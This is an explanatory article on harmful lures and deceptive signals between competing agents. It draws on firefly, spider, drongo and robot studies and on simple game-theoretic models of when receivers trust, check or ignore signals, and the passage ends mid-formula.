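# Harmful lures and exploitative signals among competing artificial agents

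## What counts as a harmful lure

A harmful lure is a signal that draws another agent into an action that leaves it worse off and benefits the sender. An agent here is any animal, robot or program that chooses its actions in response to its surroundings. Predators use lures to catch prey, and some animals use them to clear rivals away from food. Researchers have also found lures, or things very like them, among evolved robots, trading programs and AI agents built on language models.

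*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes a simple case. Simulated robots with blue lights shared an arena with a food source, and their control programs evolved. When the robots were unrelated and each competed for its own score, they evolved to shine their lights far from the food. Other robots still tended to drive towards the light, and the groups fed less well than groups without working lights.

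The robot that shines is the sender, and the robot that drives towards it is the receiver. The light's role changed over the generations. At first the robots flashed at random. Robots that had found food stayed beside it, so more light came from there than from anywhere else, and a robot that steered by the light would tend to find food. At that stage the light was a cue, because it informed other robots but had not been produced or selected to do so. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is how the robots became attracted to blue light. Shining far from the food then gave a robot an advantage, because it reduced competition for the food. The light had become a signal, meaning an act, message or feature that changes another agent's behaviour and exists because it does so.

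That definition is a looser version of one by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, which Stegmann (2013) discusses in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*. They define a signal as something that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. For machines, "evolved" has to include training, learning and deliberate design. One sound can be both a signal and a cue. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to ward off predators, which makes it a signal. But warm snakes, which are more agile, rattle faster than cold ones, and ground squirrels grow more vigilant when they hear a warm snake. The speed of the rattle is a cue because it did not evolve to inform squirrels about the snake's temperature.

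Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "signal" more loosely, for any observable output that carries information about a person, company or product. That definition suits a study of how companies look to the public, but it is too broad here, because a trader whose ordinary activity happens to mislead a rival has not lured anyone.

### The four conditions

A signal is a harmful lure when all of these hold:

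1. The signal changes what the receiver does, by drawing it into some action such as approaching, fleeing, buying or bidding.
2. The receiver ends up worse off than if it had ignored the signal.
3. The sender gains from the receiver's response.
4. The signal works because responding to signals of that kind usually pays.

To see how the conditions fit together, suppose a signal seems to indicate food, and the receiver cannot tell an honest signal from a lure until it reaches the source.

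| | Receiver responds | Receiver ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signal | sender +1, receiver +4 | sender 0, receiver 0 |
| Lure | sender +3, receiver −6 | sender 0, receiver 0 |

If a share *q* of these signals are lures, a receiver that always responds earns an average of 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q* points per signal. This is better than ignoring them as long as *q* is below 0.4. If one signal in five is a lure, for example, the receiver averages 2 points per signal by responding, even though it loses 6 points on each lure. When *q* is above 0.4, a sensible receiver stops responding and the lures stop working.

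Condition 4 borrows biologists' idea of a signal that is "honest on average". Such a signal can sometimes be inaccurate, as long as it carries enough information, often enough, that the receiver does better by assessing it than by ignoring it (Searcy and Nowicki, *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, 2005). But an unreliable signal may also exploit a sensory bias, a readiness to respond that the receiver already has (Searcy and Nowicki, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, 2019). In that case, the condition has to cover whatever made the readiness useful as well as the signals themselves.

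Lures differ in where the sender's gain comes from. In an extractive lure, the sender takes something from the victim, such as its body, money or data. The standard example is the female *Photuris* firefly that imitates another species' mating flash and eats the male that answers. In a diversionary lure, the sender gains because a rival goes elsewhere or wastes resources, as when an animal gives a false alarm call to scare competitors off food. A diversionary lure benefits the sender only if both parties want the same thing, whereas an extractive lure can benefit the sender even when they compete for nothing. Diversionary lures may also be harder to spot, because nothing passes from victim to sender.

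### What is not a lure

Concealment means withholding information that would help a rival, without sending anything that draws the rival into harm. In a later experiment by Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, robots came to shine their lights less often beside the food. Plants might do something similar. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* presents a model in which a plant under attack can benefit from suppressing cues of the attack, because neighbours that compete with it are then less able to defend themselves. In both cases the rivals lose help, but they receive no signal that they would have done better to ignore.

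The biologist Marc Hauser has argued that an animal deceives if it benefits from staying silent where its kind normally calls, but Searcy and Nowicki disagree. Suppose an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. Others would benefit from hearing about small finds too, but the call still reliably indicates large ones, and the animal breaks no convention by staying silent about the rest. Silence could be deceptive if receivers had learned to treat it as a sign of safety.

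Bluffing and protective mimicry are harder to exclude from the definition. Red deer stags compete by roaring, and strong stags roar more often. In a worked example from Stegmann, a stag starts with even odds that its rival is weak, hears frequent roaring, and should then put the chance at about 6 per cent, so giving way is sensible. But if the rival is one of the few weak stags that roar often, the stag has given up a contest it could have won, and the bluffer has gained. Similarly, a predator misses a safe meal when it avoids a harmless snake with the coloured rings of a venomous coral snake. On payoffs alone, both cases can count as harmful lures. The first condition excludes them, because a lure draws the receiver into doing something, while the bluff and the coloured rings make it call off a challenge or an attack against the sender. This distinction is more a convention than a discovery,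 and a false alarm call is close to the line. It counts as a lure because the rivals abandon food rather than a fight with the caller.

The remaining neighbours are easier to sort:

- **Jamming** drowns a channel in noise. The receiver loses information, but it does not act on the noise as if noise usually led to something good, so condition 4 fails.
- **An honest warning**, such as the rattle, changes what a predator does and benefits the snake. The predator that backs away also avoids a bite, so condition 2 fails.
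- **Price collusion** can run on signals too, when a seller uses its published prices to invite competitors to keep theirs high. A competitor that accepts makes more money, so again condition 2 fails. The losers are the customers, and it is not their response that makes the signal work.

### Does a lure need an intention or a false belief?

The four conditions leave out what the sender wants and what the receiver believes. On the traditional view in philosophy, however, as Fallis and Lewis describe it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, you deceive someone only if you intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Biologists call this intentional deception and contrast it with functional deception, which depends only on effects and on a history of selection or learning.

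Searcy and Nowicki define deception by its function. A receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, the response benefits the signaller, and X is not the case. In a false alarm call, Y is the call, X is a predator nearby, and the response is to flee. The definition leaves out mental states because they are very hard to measure in animals, and because a false alarm should have the same costs and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention. The same reasoning applies to a trading program. Intention still matters for blame, and perhaps for prediction, since a sender that understands why one lure worked may be able to invent another.

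The philosopher Brian Skyrms put the functional idea into a mathematical form that can apply to bacteria. On his account, a signal carries information when it changes how probable the possible states of the world are for the receiver. It is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deception if the sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense.

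Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's test counts far too much as deception. Suppose there is a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, but the probability that the ball is under it has gone up. Under Skyrms's test this is misinformation, even though you have only learned something true.

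Fallis and Lewis find the same pattern in one of Skyrms's own games, which they retell as a story about mating. Females of an imaginary species live on land, in water or in both, and the three types are equally common. Land and amphibious females give one signal, and aquatic females give another. A male that receives the shared signal does best to go to the beach, where he earns 8 and the female earns 10. If he knew that she was amphibious, he would choose the water, where he would earn 10 and she would earn only 2. Under Skyrms's definition, the amphibious female is a deceiver. Fallis and Lewis think she only withholds part of the truth, because her signal correctly rules out an aquatic female and leaves the other two types equally likely.

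To fix this, they call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They accept the awkward consequence that, on this definition, a predatory firefly is being sneaky but is not deceiving the male it eats. Once these predators are established, the mating flash accurately indicates either a real mate or a predator, in their usual proportions.

One reply is to look at what the receiver's inner state represents. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) say that a trait deceives if its function is to partly copy something and thereby cause the same state in the receiver that the real thing would cause, but with false content. The firefly's flash is deceptive by this definition, because the male's state represents a mate and there isn't one. Two foul-tasting butterflies that resemble each other are not deceptive, because a bird that cannot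 tell which of them it has found has not formed a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later offered their own account of content, on which mimicry does mislead its victim. The dispute is therefore about whether the flash means "mate" or "mate or predator", which the payoffs alone do not settle.

The four conditions avoid the question, but they class some signalling that benefits both sides overall as a harmful lure. In the case of the amphibious female, a male that ignored all signals would always try the water, his best bet without information, and would earn 10 with her. Her signal therefore lowers his payoff by 2 and earns her 8. Responding to that signal gives males an average payoff of 8, against 5 for ignoring it. So her signal counts as a harmful lure, if a mild one, even though signalling raises the average payoff from 6.7 to 8.7 for males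 and from 4 to 10 for females. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that functional theories class some perfectly cooperative signalling as manipulative and deceptive.

The complaint that this definition is too broad has force if "lure" means deceit. It has less if the word means only that one party gained from another's loss in a particular encounter, because the size of the loss can be judged separately. A definition that includes a small conflict over where to mate seems better than one that excludes the firefly that lures its prey, particularly for artificial agents, where people may know the payoffs long before they can agree on what a program represents.

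### Four hard cases

**A decoy set to catch an attacker.** Network defenders sometimes set up honeynets, groups of fake machines that look worth breaking into. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) describes defenders who send attackers false information to waste their resources or draw them away from critical assets. In the paper's model, the receiver does better by guessing the sender's type correctly, and the sender does better when the receiver guesses wrong, which is the conflict behind conditions 2 and 3. If machines that look valuable usually are, condition 4 also holds, and the decoy is a diversionary lure. "Harmful" refers only to the effect on the receiver, so a bank's decoy server can qualify just as a thief's fake bank page can.

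Whether an exaggerated advertisement is a harmful lure depends partly on what the buyer would have done without it, which is often hard to establish in real markets. For example, a vendor charges 4 for a tool that it claims is worth 10 to the buyer but is really worth 6, so the buyer comes out 2 ahead. If the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing, the advertisement is false but not a harmful lure. If the buyer would otherwise have bought a competitor's tool and come out 3 ahead, the advertisement leaves it 1 worse off and is a harmful lure, provided that advertisements of that kind are usually worth heeding.

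**A true statement can be a harmful lure if it is chosen to mislead.** Artiga and Paternotte give the example of a double bluff. A speaker who knows that a listener distrusts him says that a road is dangerous, which he thinks is true, so that the listener will take it to be safe. This is a lure if the listener would otherwise have stayed off the road and the speaker benefits from what happens there. It works by exploiting the listener's habit of disbelieving the speaker, which usually works out better for the listener. A seller who recites only the true facts in a product's favour exploits the habit of acting on true statements, which also usually works out well.

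**A signal can harm a rival by accident.** An animal might mistake a shadow for a hawk, give an alarm call, and eat the food its rivals leave behind. Searcy and Nowicki call a false signal an "error" if it brings the signaller no benefit, but this call brought one by luck. Fallis and Lewis argue that a lucky benefit is not enough, because the benefit has to explain why the signal keeps occurring. In one of their games, a misleading signal passes Skyrms's test because it earns the sender 4, and the sender would earn nothing if the receiver knew the truth. But an uninformative signal would earn the sender 12 in the same situation, and the sender's average payoff there is 4.5, so selection would make the misleading signal rarer over time.

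An alarm call given by mistake is not a lure, even if the caller gets food as a result. It becomes one if the food leads the animal to give false alarms more often. One record of an AI agent misdirecting a competitor is not enough to tell whether the signal was a mistake or a lure. A better test is to remove the sender's gain and see whether the agent sends the signal less often.

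## Animals that lure prey and rivals with false signals

Biologists can show directly that a signal lures an animal by reproducing the signal without the sender. They have imitated firefly flashes with a flashlight and played bird sounds through a loudspeaker, and the victims still responded.

Most of the lures that biologists have studied copy something. Biologists call what is copied the model, the animal that copies it the mimic, and the receiver that confuses the two the dupe. For example, a predatory female *Photuris* firefly answers a male of another species with the flash of his own species' females. Those females are the model, the *Photuris* female is the mimic, and the male is the dupe. The model can also be the sender's own honest signal, as when a bird gives its ordinary alarm call with no predator present.

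In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite uses resemblance to attract its victim or avoid alarming it. Of these two kinds of mimicry, only the attracting kind is a lure. False alarm calls are also lures, but they are not aggressive mimicry because they alarm the victim.

A resemblance that people can see is weak evidence that an animal is deceived. *Gasteracantha* orb-web spiders, whose bright bodies may remind us of flowers, seem to attract insects by exploiting a sensory bias, and their colours need not resemble any particular object, according to *Crab Spider Lures Prey In Flowerless Neighborhoods*. In that case, the spider lures prey without imitating a model. A copy that looks poor to us can still deceive an animal, because the mimic only has to match the features that the animal checks.

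### Fireflies

Naturalists had long known that *Photuris* females eat other fireflies, and one had seen them flash back at courting males of the genus *Photinus*. *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd, 1965) showed that they lure these males as prey by imitating *Photinus* females. A *Photinus* male flashes in flight, and a perched female of his species flashes back after a characteristic delay. Lloyd was searching for females at night by imitating the males with a flashlight, and five times a *Photuris* female answered. The delay was 5.5 seconds at one site and 2.2 seconds at another, matching that of the local *Photinus* females in each case.

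He watched one of these hunters for half an hour. She answered twelve passing males, and all of them came at least part of the way towards her. She dimmed her flashes as they approached. Eight got within a metre before she stopped answering, but she caught only the last male.

The best evidence that the flash itself attracts the males came from the fifth encounter. Lloyd had tried and failed to attract males of one species with various flashlight techniques. Then a *Photuris* female answered his light, and when he copied her reply, he attracted several, but not all, of the males he tested. A flashlight doesn't look or smell like a firefly, so the flash alone must have attracted them.

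In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) measured how often *Photuris lugubris* females succeeded in luring and catching *Photinus palaciosi* males in a Mexican forest. The female exchanged flashes with at least one male in 83 of 92 observations, but caught one in only 9 of the 92, or 9.8 per cent. This rate is per female watched. Females generally attracted several males, so the risk to each male was probably lower. The observers may also have missed some females that caught a male early in the night. Lloyd's later counts for another *Photuris* species ranged from 4 to 54 per cent across four kinds of prey, and he did not explain the variation.

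Females that exchanged more flashes had more males come within 5 centimetres, which is striking distance (r = 0.65). But females with more males flying nearby also had more close approaches (r = 0.46), and having more males nearby would also increase the number of exchanges. Lloyd's flashlight experiment is therefore better evidence of causation, even though he tested far fewer animals.

The males' behaviour may partly explain the low capture rate. A *P. palaciosi* male courting a female of his own species flies directly to her. With a *Photuris* female, he often stays in the air for several minutes, exchanging flashes from less than a metre away, and drops out of reach if she approaches. Maquitico and colleagues base this contrast on field impressions and did not measure it. If they are right, a male lured close by false signals can still be wary enough to escape.

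### Bolas spiders

A bolas spider hunts moths by swinging a ball of glue on a short thread. Ordinary sticky webs hold moths poorly because the scales on a moth's body and wings come off on the silk (Yeargan 1994, *Biology of Bolas Spiders*). The ball is much wetter than the glue on a web and probably flows past the scales to the body underneath. But the spider can only use it on a moth that flies very close.

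Several of these bolas spiders look like bird droppings to people, but they apparently smell like female moths to male moths. Early observers suspected that the spiders used a scent humans could not detect. Eberhard (1977), in *Aggressive chemical mimicry by a bolas spider*, concluded that mature female spiders attract prey with a substance that mimics the sex pheromone of the fall armyworm moth. Yeargan describes this evidence as circumstantial but convincing. Stowe, Tumlinson and Heath (1987), in *Chemical mimicry*, later provided chemical evidence. They analysed what hunting spiders of a related species gave off and found three compounds that also occur in the pheromones of some of the moths that species eats.

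About 90 per cent of the moths that bolas spiders capture are males of the target species, according to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*. Chance collisions would bring in both sexes, and spiders that catch moths in tall "ladder" webs, with no known attractant, do catch both. The glue ball does not seem to attract the moths, because Eberhard (1980), in *The Natural History and Behavior of the Bolas Spider Mastophora dizzydeani*, saw moths approach spiders that were in the hunting position but had no ball.

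Bolas spiders often miss the moths they lure. Eberhard saw 21 strikes, 12 of which missed, and most of the moths that escaped did not seem to come back. His 1977 study still found that bolas spiders caught prey at about the same rate as a conventional web spider of similar size. The lure seems to make up for the lack of a web, but it does not make the bolas spider an unusually successful hunter.

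Nobody knows whether the moth takes the scent for a female or just flies up any plume containing the right chemicals. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* suggests testing whether the moth expects to find a whole female at the end of the plume. Such an experiment could help settle this version of the earlier dispute about whether a firefly's flash means "mate".

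### *Portia*

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders, often in the victims' own webs. A web spider detects trapped insects by the vibrations they make in the silk. *Portia* moves and tenses the silk with its legs and other appendages, and some of the resulting vibrations imitate those of a trapped insect. Luring the web spider closer can be dangerous because it is also a predator and may kill *Portia*.

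*Portia* and similar web invaders send different signals to different victims. *Extended spider cognition* describes how they provoke a small orb weaver into a full attack on an insect that is not there, but draw a larger, more dangerous one to the edge of its web with vibrations that do not set off a full attack. The resident spiders' behaviour fits the idea that the signals control them, but this comparison alone does not prove it, because the spiders differ in size as well as in the signal they receive.

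In 1993 the biologists Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox described how *Portia* can use trial and error to find a signal that works. It makes various vibrations until one gets a useful response from the resident spider, and then repeats that one. If the resident stops responding, *Portia* tries others again. So it does not need an inherited signal for every kind of spider it might meet.

Biologists know less about how often this ends in a capture than they do for the fireflies. They have mostly studied visual lures, such as web decorations and bright bodies, and *The evolution of prey-attraction strategies in spiders* calls chemical and vibratory lures "extremely understudied" by comparison.

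### Drongos and false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that follows other animals, such as meerkats and ground-feeding birds called pied babblers, while they forage. It gives alarm calls when it sees a predator, and the animals run for cover. But when one of them finds a large item of food, the drongo may give a false alarm call and take what the victim leaves behind. The lure is diversionary, though it is close to extractive, since the victim had already found the food.

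In *Fork-tailed drongos use deceptive mimicked alarm calls to steal food*, Flower (2011) tested whether the drongos' victims could tell false alarm calls from true ones. He recorded both kinds and played them to meerkats and babblers. The animals were as likely to abandon their food for a false alarm as for a true one, but less likely to do so for other drongo calls, as National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports. Their responses are better evidence of deception than a resemblance between recordings, because they show that the victims treat false alarms like true ones.

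*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports that drongos steal 23 per cent of their food by weight, counting thefts with and without false alarms. About half of the thefts in the 2011 study involved a false alarm. If those thefts bring in about as much food as the others, false alarms may supply a little over a tenth of the diet.

Flower and colleagues list 51 types of alarm call that drongos use in false alarms. Of these, 45 imitate other species, and a single bird has between 9 and 32 types. To see what the imitations add, they gave food to 20 babblers and played each one four drongo calls at 20-minute intervals: a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, an imitation of a starling's alarm and an imitation of a babbler's. They timed how long each babbler took to start feeding again.

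The babblers stopped feeding for longer after all three alarms than after the territorial call, and for longer after the two imitations than after the drongo's own alarm. They responded no more strongly to the imitated babbler alarm than to the imitated starling alarm. This is a little puzzling, because wild drongos tend to imitate the species they are robbing. The researchers suggest that starlings may be reliable callers, and that copying the target could be a good rule of thumb for a bird that robs many species.

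A second experiment tested the effect of changing the call. Each of 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers returned to their food sooner by the third. When the third call was different, they stayed away about as long as they had at first. This happened whether the switch was from the drongo's own alarm to the starling imitation or the reverse, so the babblers kept responding because the call changed, not because the new call was a better imitation.

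Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed their call 74 per cent of the time, and they were more likely to change it if the previous attempt had failed. After a failure, they were also more likely to succeed if they switched. This last result is weaker than the playback result because it comes from 60 attempts and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The drongos also chose when to switch, so they may have switched when their chances were already better.

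Most reports of false alarms over food are not backed by such experiments. For example, people have seen blue jays imitate hawks and clear other birds from feeders, but *Vocal mimicry in Corvids* treats these reports as anecdotal. Golden snub-nosed monkeys give more apparently false alarms when competition for food is high. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* acknowledges that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress, and that only playbacks could test whether the false alarms work like genuine ones.

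### What the victims lose

A moth stuck to a glue ball has clearly lost by responding to the lure. The average loss per response is harder to estimate because most animals that respond to a lure escape. A male firefly that escapes has still spent time and energy and may have missed a real female, but Maquitico and colleagues could only say that he probably suffered these losses. Measuring them would require comparing males that respond with similar males that do not, and few studies of lures measure the effects on victims at all.

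A drongo perched above a group of babblers makes a quiet "twank" call every four or five seconds, signalling that it is there and may be keeping watch. In *Singing for Your Supper*, Radford, Bell and colleagues (2011) compared the same babblers in the two minutes before and after a drongo arrived. With the drongo there, the babblers looked up less often, spread out more and caught more food. Playing the twank call through a loudspeaker had much the same effect, although the babblers generally changed their behaviour more when one of their own group was keeping watch.

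Radford and colleagues suggest that the call may have begun as a way of manipulating the babblers, because a babbler that finds more food gives the drongo more to steal. They argue that the benefit to babblers could now be large enough to weaken selection for defences against drongos. They did not compare the amount of food gained with the amount stolen, so it is unclear whether a babbler is better off with a drongo around.

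Each false alarm is still a harmful lure, because a babbler that ignored it would have kept its food. But the number of false alarms would be a poor measure of the harm drongos do, since they also provide a service.

### Fixed, learned and flexible lures

"Fixed" and "learned" describe where a signal comes from, while "flexible" means that the animal changes it to suit the situation. People often contrast fixed lures with learned or flexible ones as if this were a single distinction, but *Portia*'s signals can be largely inherited and still be very flexible.

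| Sender | Where the signal comes from | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| Bolas spider | chemicals the spider makes | time of night |
| *Photuris* firefly | probably inherited | species of the passing male |
| *Portia* | inherited abilities, plus trial and error during the hunt | the resident's size and response |
| Drongo | many calls copied from other species | the target, and whether the last attempt failed |

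Once a fixed lure has evolved, the sender needs little to use it. The bolas spider needs the right chemistry and has to hunt when the right moths are flying, but it does not need to know anything about the individual moth. It catches males of different species by changing its chemical blend over the night, but if the moths stopped responding to these blends, new ones would probably have to evolve.

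A *Photuris* female that hunts several species has to recognise which species a flashing male belongs to and give the matching reply. Individuals can also learn false signals. Young drongos follow adults on their raids and then make false alarms themselves, so they probably learn by watching. This takes time and needs others to copy, but it lets a drongo add a call that its species has not evolved.

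An animal can adjust a lure by its results only if it has several signals to choose from, can tell whether the last one worked, and gets another chance at the victim. The last condition may explain much of the difference between these animals. A moth that escapes a bolas spider usually leaves for good, so the spider has little use for a second signal. *Portia* is in the web with its victim, and a drongo may stay with the same animals for several hours a day, so both can try another signal.

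An animal can send these false signals without understanding what its victim believes. A drongo, for example, could do well by following a simple rule, such as using a different call after a failure. Some researchers treat a mixture of honest and dishonest alarms as a sign that an animal can attribute mental states to others, but Flower and colleagues point out that similar behaviour in different species may have different mechanisms.

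*Portia* can also behave flexibly without training. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider looked out from a tower at two displays, one of prey spiders and one of leaves. To reach the prey, it had to climb down and walk away from the displays to find the start of the right path, and by then the experimenters had emptied both displays. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose correctly, although none had any experience of the apparatus. The experiment tested route planning rather than signalling. Its result is compatible with *Portia*'s use of trial and error during a hunt, which is still a kind of learning.

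Lures that consist only of behaviour seem to be much rarer than those built into an animal's body. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, say that researchers have consistently documented them in only a few species. This may be because behavioural lures demand more of the sender, or because researchers notice a worm-shaped tongue more easily than a well-timed call.

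Flexibility has limits as well, because a babbler might eventually get used to every call in a drongo's repertoire, or learn to distrust a particular drongo whatever call it uses. Siberian jays pay attention to who is calling, and their neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at a group's food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger.

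## Why receivers keep responding to signals that sometimes harm them

Babblers keep fleeing from drongo alarms even though some of the alarms are false. If fleeing only ever lost them food, babblers that ignored drongos would eat better than the rest, and the habit would die out. It survives because other alarms are true. How many false alarms a receiver can tolerate depends on how much it gains from a true signal and how much it loses to a lure.

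### When responding pays

In the earlier example of food signals, responding paid as long as fewer than 40 per cent of them were lures. The same sum works for any payoffs. If a fraction *q* of signals are lures, and a receiver gains *b* from each true signal and loses *c* on each lure, responding earns an average of (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc* per signal. This is better than ignoring the signals when

*q* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

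If *b* is 10 and *c* is 40, the limit is 10/50, or 20 per cent. A receiver that always responds gains an average of 5 points per signal when one signal in ten is a lure, even though each lure cancels the gains from four true signals. If three in ten are lures, it loses an average of 5 points per signal and should stop responding.

The limit falls as lures become more harmful. The table's last column applies to the next step, in which receivers can give up 2 points to check a signal.

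| Loss from one lure (*c*) | Responding pays while lures are below | With a check costing 2, lures settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 40 | 20% | 5% |
| 90 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 990 | 1% | 0.2% |

Receivers can keep responding to a signal that is sometimes a fatal lure, as long as the lure is rare enough. Biologists usually measure harm in lost offspring, and an animal that dies loses the offspring it would otherwise have had, which is a large but finite number.

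Natural selection can favour animals that respond when responding benefits them overall, and learning can produce the same behaviour, so the receiver doesn't have to weigh the benefits and harms itself.

### Paying to check

Receivers can often find out more before they respond to a signal, but doing so can take time and energy or expose them to danger. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, point out that a red deer stag can get an honest roaring contest from a rival only by roaring hard himself, which may exhaust them both. A female who judges males by how long they display has to stay and watch, perhaps with predators nearby. Dawkins and Guilford argue that receivers will therefore usually settle for less demanding and less reliable signals, and test them only occasionally.

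To put this into the model, let a check cost *i* and reveal every lure. A receiver that checks responds only to true signals, so it averages (1 − *q*)*b* − *i*. A receiver that trusts every signal averages (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc*. Checking is better when *qc* is greater than *i*, or in other words when

*q* > *i*/*c*.

With *i* = 2 and *c* = 40, the receiver should trust every signal if fewer than 5 per cent are false, and check each one if between 5 and 80 per cent are. Above 80 per cent, too few signals are true to make checking worthwhile, so the receiver should ignore them all. If *i* were greater than 8, checking would never be the best choice, and the receiver should switch directly from trusting to ignoring at 20 per cent.

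The fraction of lures also depends on the senders. Suppose that a sender loses *k* by sending a lure and gains *g* if the receiver falls for it. When every receiver trusts, luring is profitable and more senders do it. Once the fraction of lures passes 5 per cent, receivers do better to check, and the lures start to fail. Senders then start to give up luring, and when checking is no longer worthwhile, receivers go back to trusting.

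At one point, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Receivers do equally well by checking or trusting when *q* = *i*/*c*. Senders do equally well by luring or not luring when a lure's expected net gain is zero, which happens when the probability that receivers trust a signal without checking it is *k*/*g*. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes two kinds of behaviour. If *k* is 3 and *g* is 30, receivers trust one signal in ten and check the rest.

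Here is what happens to 1,000 signals at that point:

- 950 are true, and they bring the receivers 9,500 points.
- 50 are lures. Receivers catch 45 of them and fall for 5, which costs 200 points.
- Receivers check 900 signals, which costs 1,800 points.
- The senders of the lures earn 150 points from the 5 successes and spend 150 on the 50 attempts.

The receivers lose 2,000 points to luring, and the senders on average gain nothing from it. Nine-tenths of the receivers' loss comes from checking, so counting only the successful lures would badly understate the damage.

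Each side's behaviour in this equilibrium also depends on the other side's payoffs. If the prize for a successful lure doubles, lures stay at 5 per cent and receivers check more often. Lures become rarer only if the receivers' payoffs change. If a check takes 0.4 off a receiver's payoff instead of 2, lures fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and if it takes off 0.04, they fall to 0.1 per cent. But they don't disappear while checking reduces the payoff at all, because if there were no lures nobody would check, and then a lure would be sure to work.

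### What the model assumes

These results assume that honest senders signal at a constant rate, that receivers cannot tell one sender from another, and that senders cannot tell which receivers will check. They also assume that a sender that gets caught loses only *k*, with no reputation or deposit at stake. Finally, they assume that there are enough potential lurers to bring lures up to 5 per cent, and that both sides adjust as their payoffs change.

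The assumption that a check always works matters most. If a check catches only half of the lures and the payoffs stay the same, a lure earns its sender an average of 15 even when every receiver checks, and the sender gives up only 3 to send it. Checking then no longer keeps lures rare, and they increase until they make up about 27 per cent of signals. At that level, a receiver that checks just breaks even, and receivers ignore four signals in five. In this example, a check has to catch more than 90 per cent of lures to deter them. In general, it has to catch a share greater than 1 − *k*/*g*, so the less a sender gives up to send a lure, the closer to perfect the check must be.

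Pawlick and colleagues analyse a game in which the receiver has a detector that misses some lies and gives some false alarms. If the receiver is already nearly sure what kind of sender it faces, it ignores both the message and the detector. When it is less sure, both sides randomise their behaviour, and some deception persists even with a good detector. Senders tell the truth more often when the detector is set to catch most lies, with more false alarms as a result, than when it is set to avoid false alarms. Deceptive senders can even do better when the detector is more accurate, because receivers are then more willing to act on messages. In this game, too, the senders' payoffs have no effect on how often they lie.

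### Manipulation and sensory traps

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to manipulate one another. Animals that can predict what others will do from small cues have an advantage, but Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, point out that this sensitivity also gives a manipulator "a key" to the animal's nervous system. According to Noble's summary in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, they predicted that conflicting interests would lead to an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, with ever more costly signals. They expected signals to shrink to "conspiratorial whispers" where interests coincide.

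In the model, receivers keep responding mainly because of *b*, the benefit they gain from true signals. A receiver that never responded could not be lured, but it would also lose that benefit.

That gain may come from a different part of the receiver's life. *The roles of sensory traps in the origin, maintenance, and breakdown of mutualism* defines a sensory trap as a mimic that triggers a behaviour in the wrong context by exploiting a response that is useful elsewhere. An anglerfish's lure, for example, resembles its prey's food. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues say that the prey respond because small moving things are usually food, not because they have been selected to respond to anglerfish. Selection has done little to stop them because anglerfish are rare.

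So *q* has to include everything that sets off the response, whether or not anyone sent it. If one small wriggling object in a thousand belongs to an anglerfish, a fish gains on average by approaching them all, as long as its life is worth less than 999 meals. A fish that refused to approach anything that looked like food would starve, so the risk can be worth taking even though 999 meals seems like very little to weigh against a life.

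Receivers can sometimes escape a trap by responding differently in different situations. Male sea lampreys attract females with a pheromone that shares a compound with the odour of larvae. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, found that migrating females did not distinguish mixtures typical of larvae from mixtures typical of males. Spawning females did, avoiding the larval odour and swimming towards the male one. The females had become more discriminating about mates without losing the older response. This is harder for the anglerfish's prey, which meet the lure in the same situation as real food.

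### Who is under more pressure to adapt?

A moth that follows a bolas spider's scent risks its life, while the spider risks only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, called this kind of imbalance the life-dinner principle, after the fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. They suggested that the stronger pressure on prey could put prey ahead in an arms race. If no other factors were involved, lures should work badly and become less effective over time.

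But any one rabbit may never meet a fox, whereas every fox has to catch rabbits. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into the same mathematical models. In their first model, selection to win encounters is stronger on the prey only if

*s* < (*ap*)² × (*N*<sub>predators</sub>/*N*<sub>prey</sub>) × (*m*<sub>predators</sub>/*m*<sub>prey</sub>).

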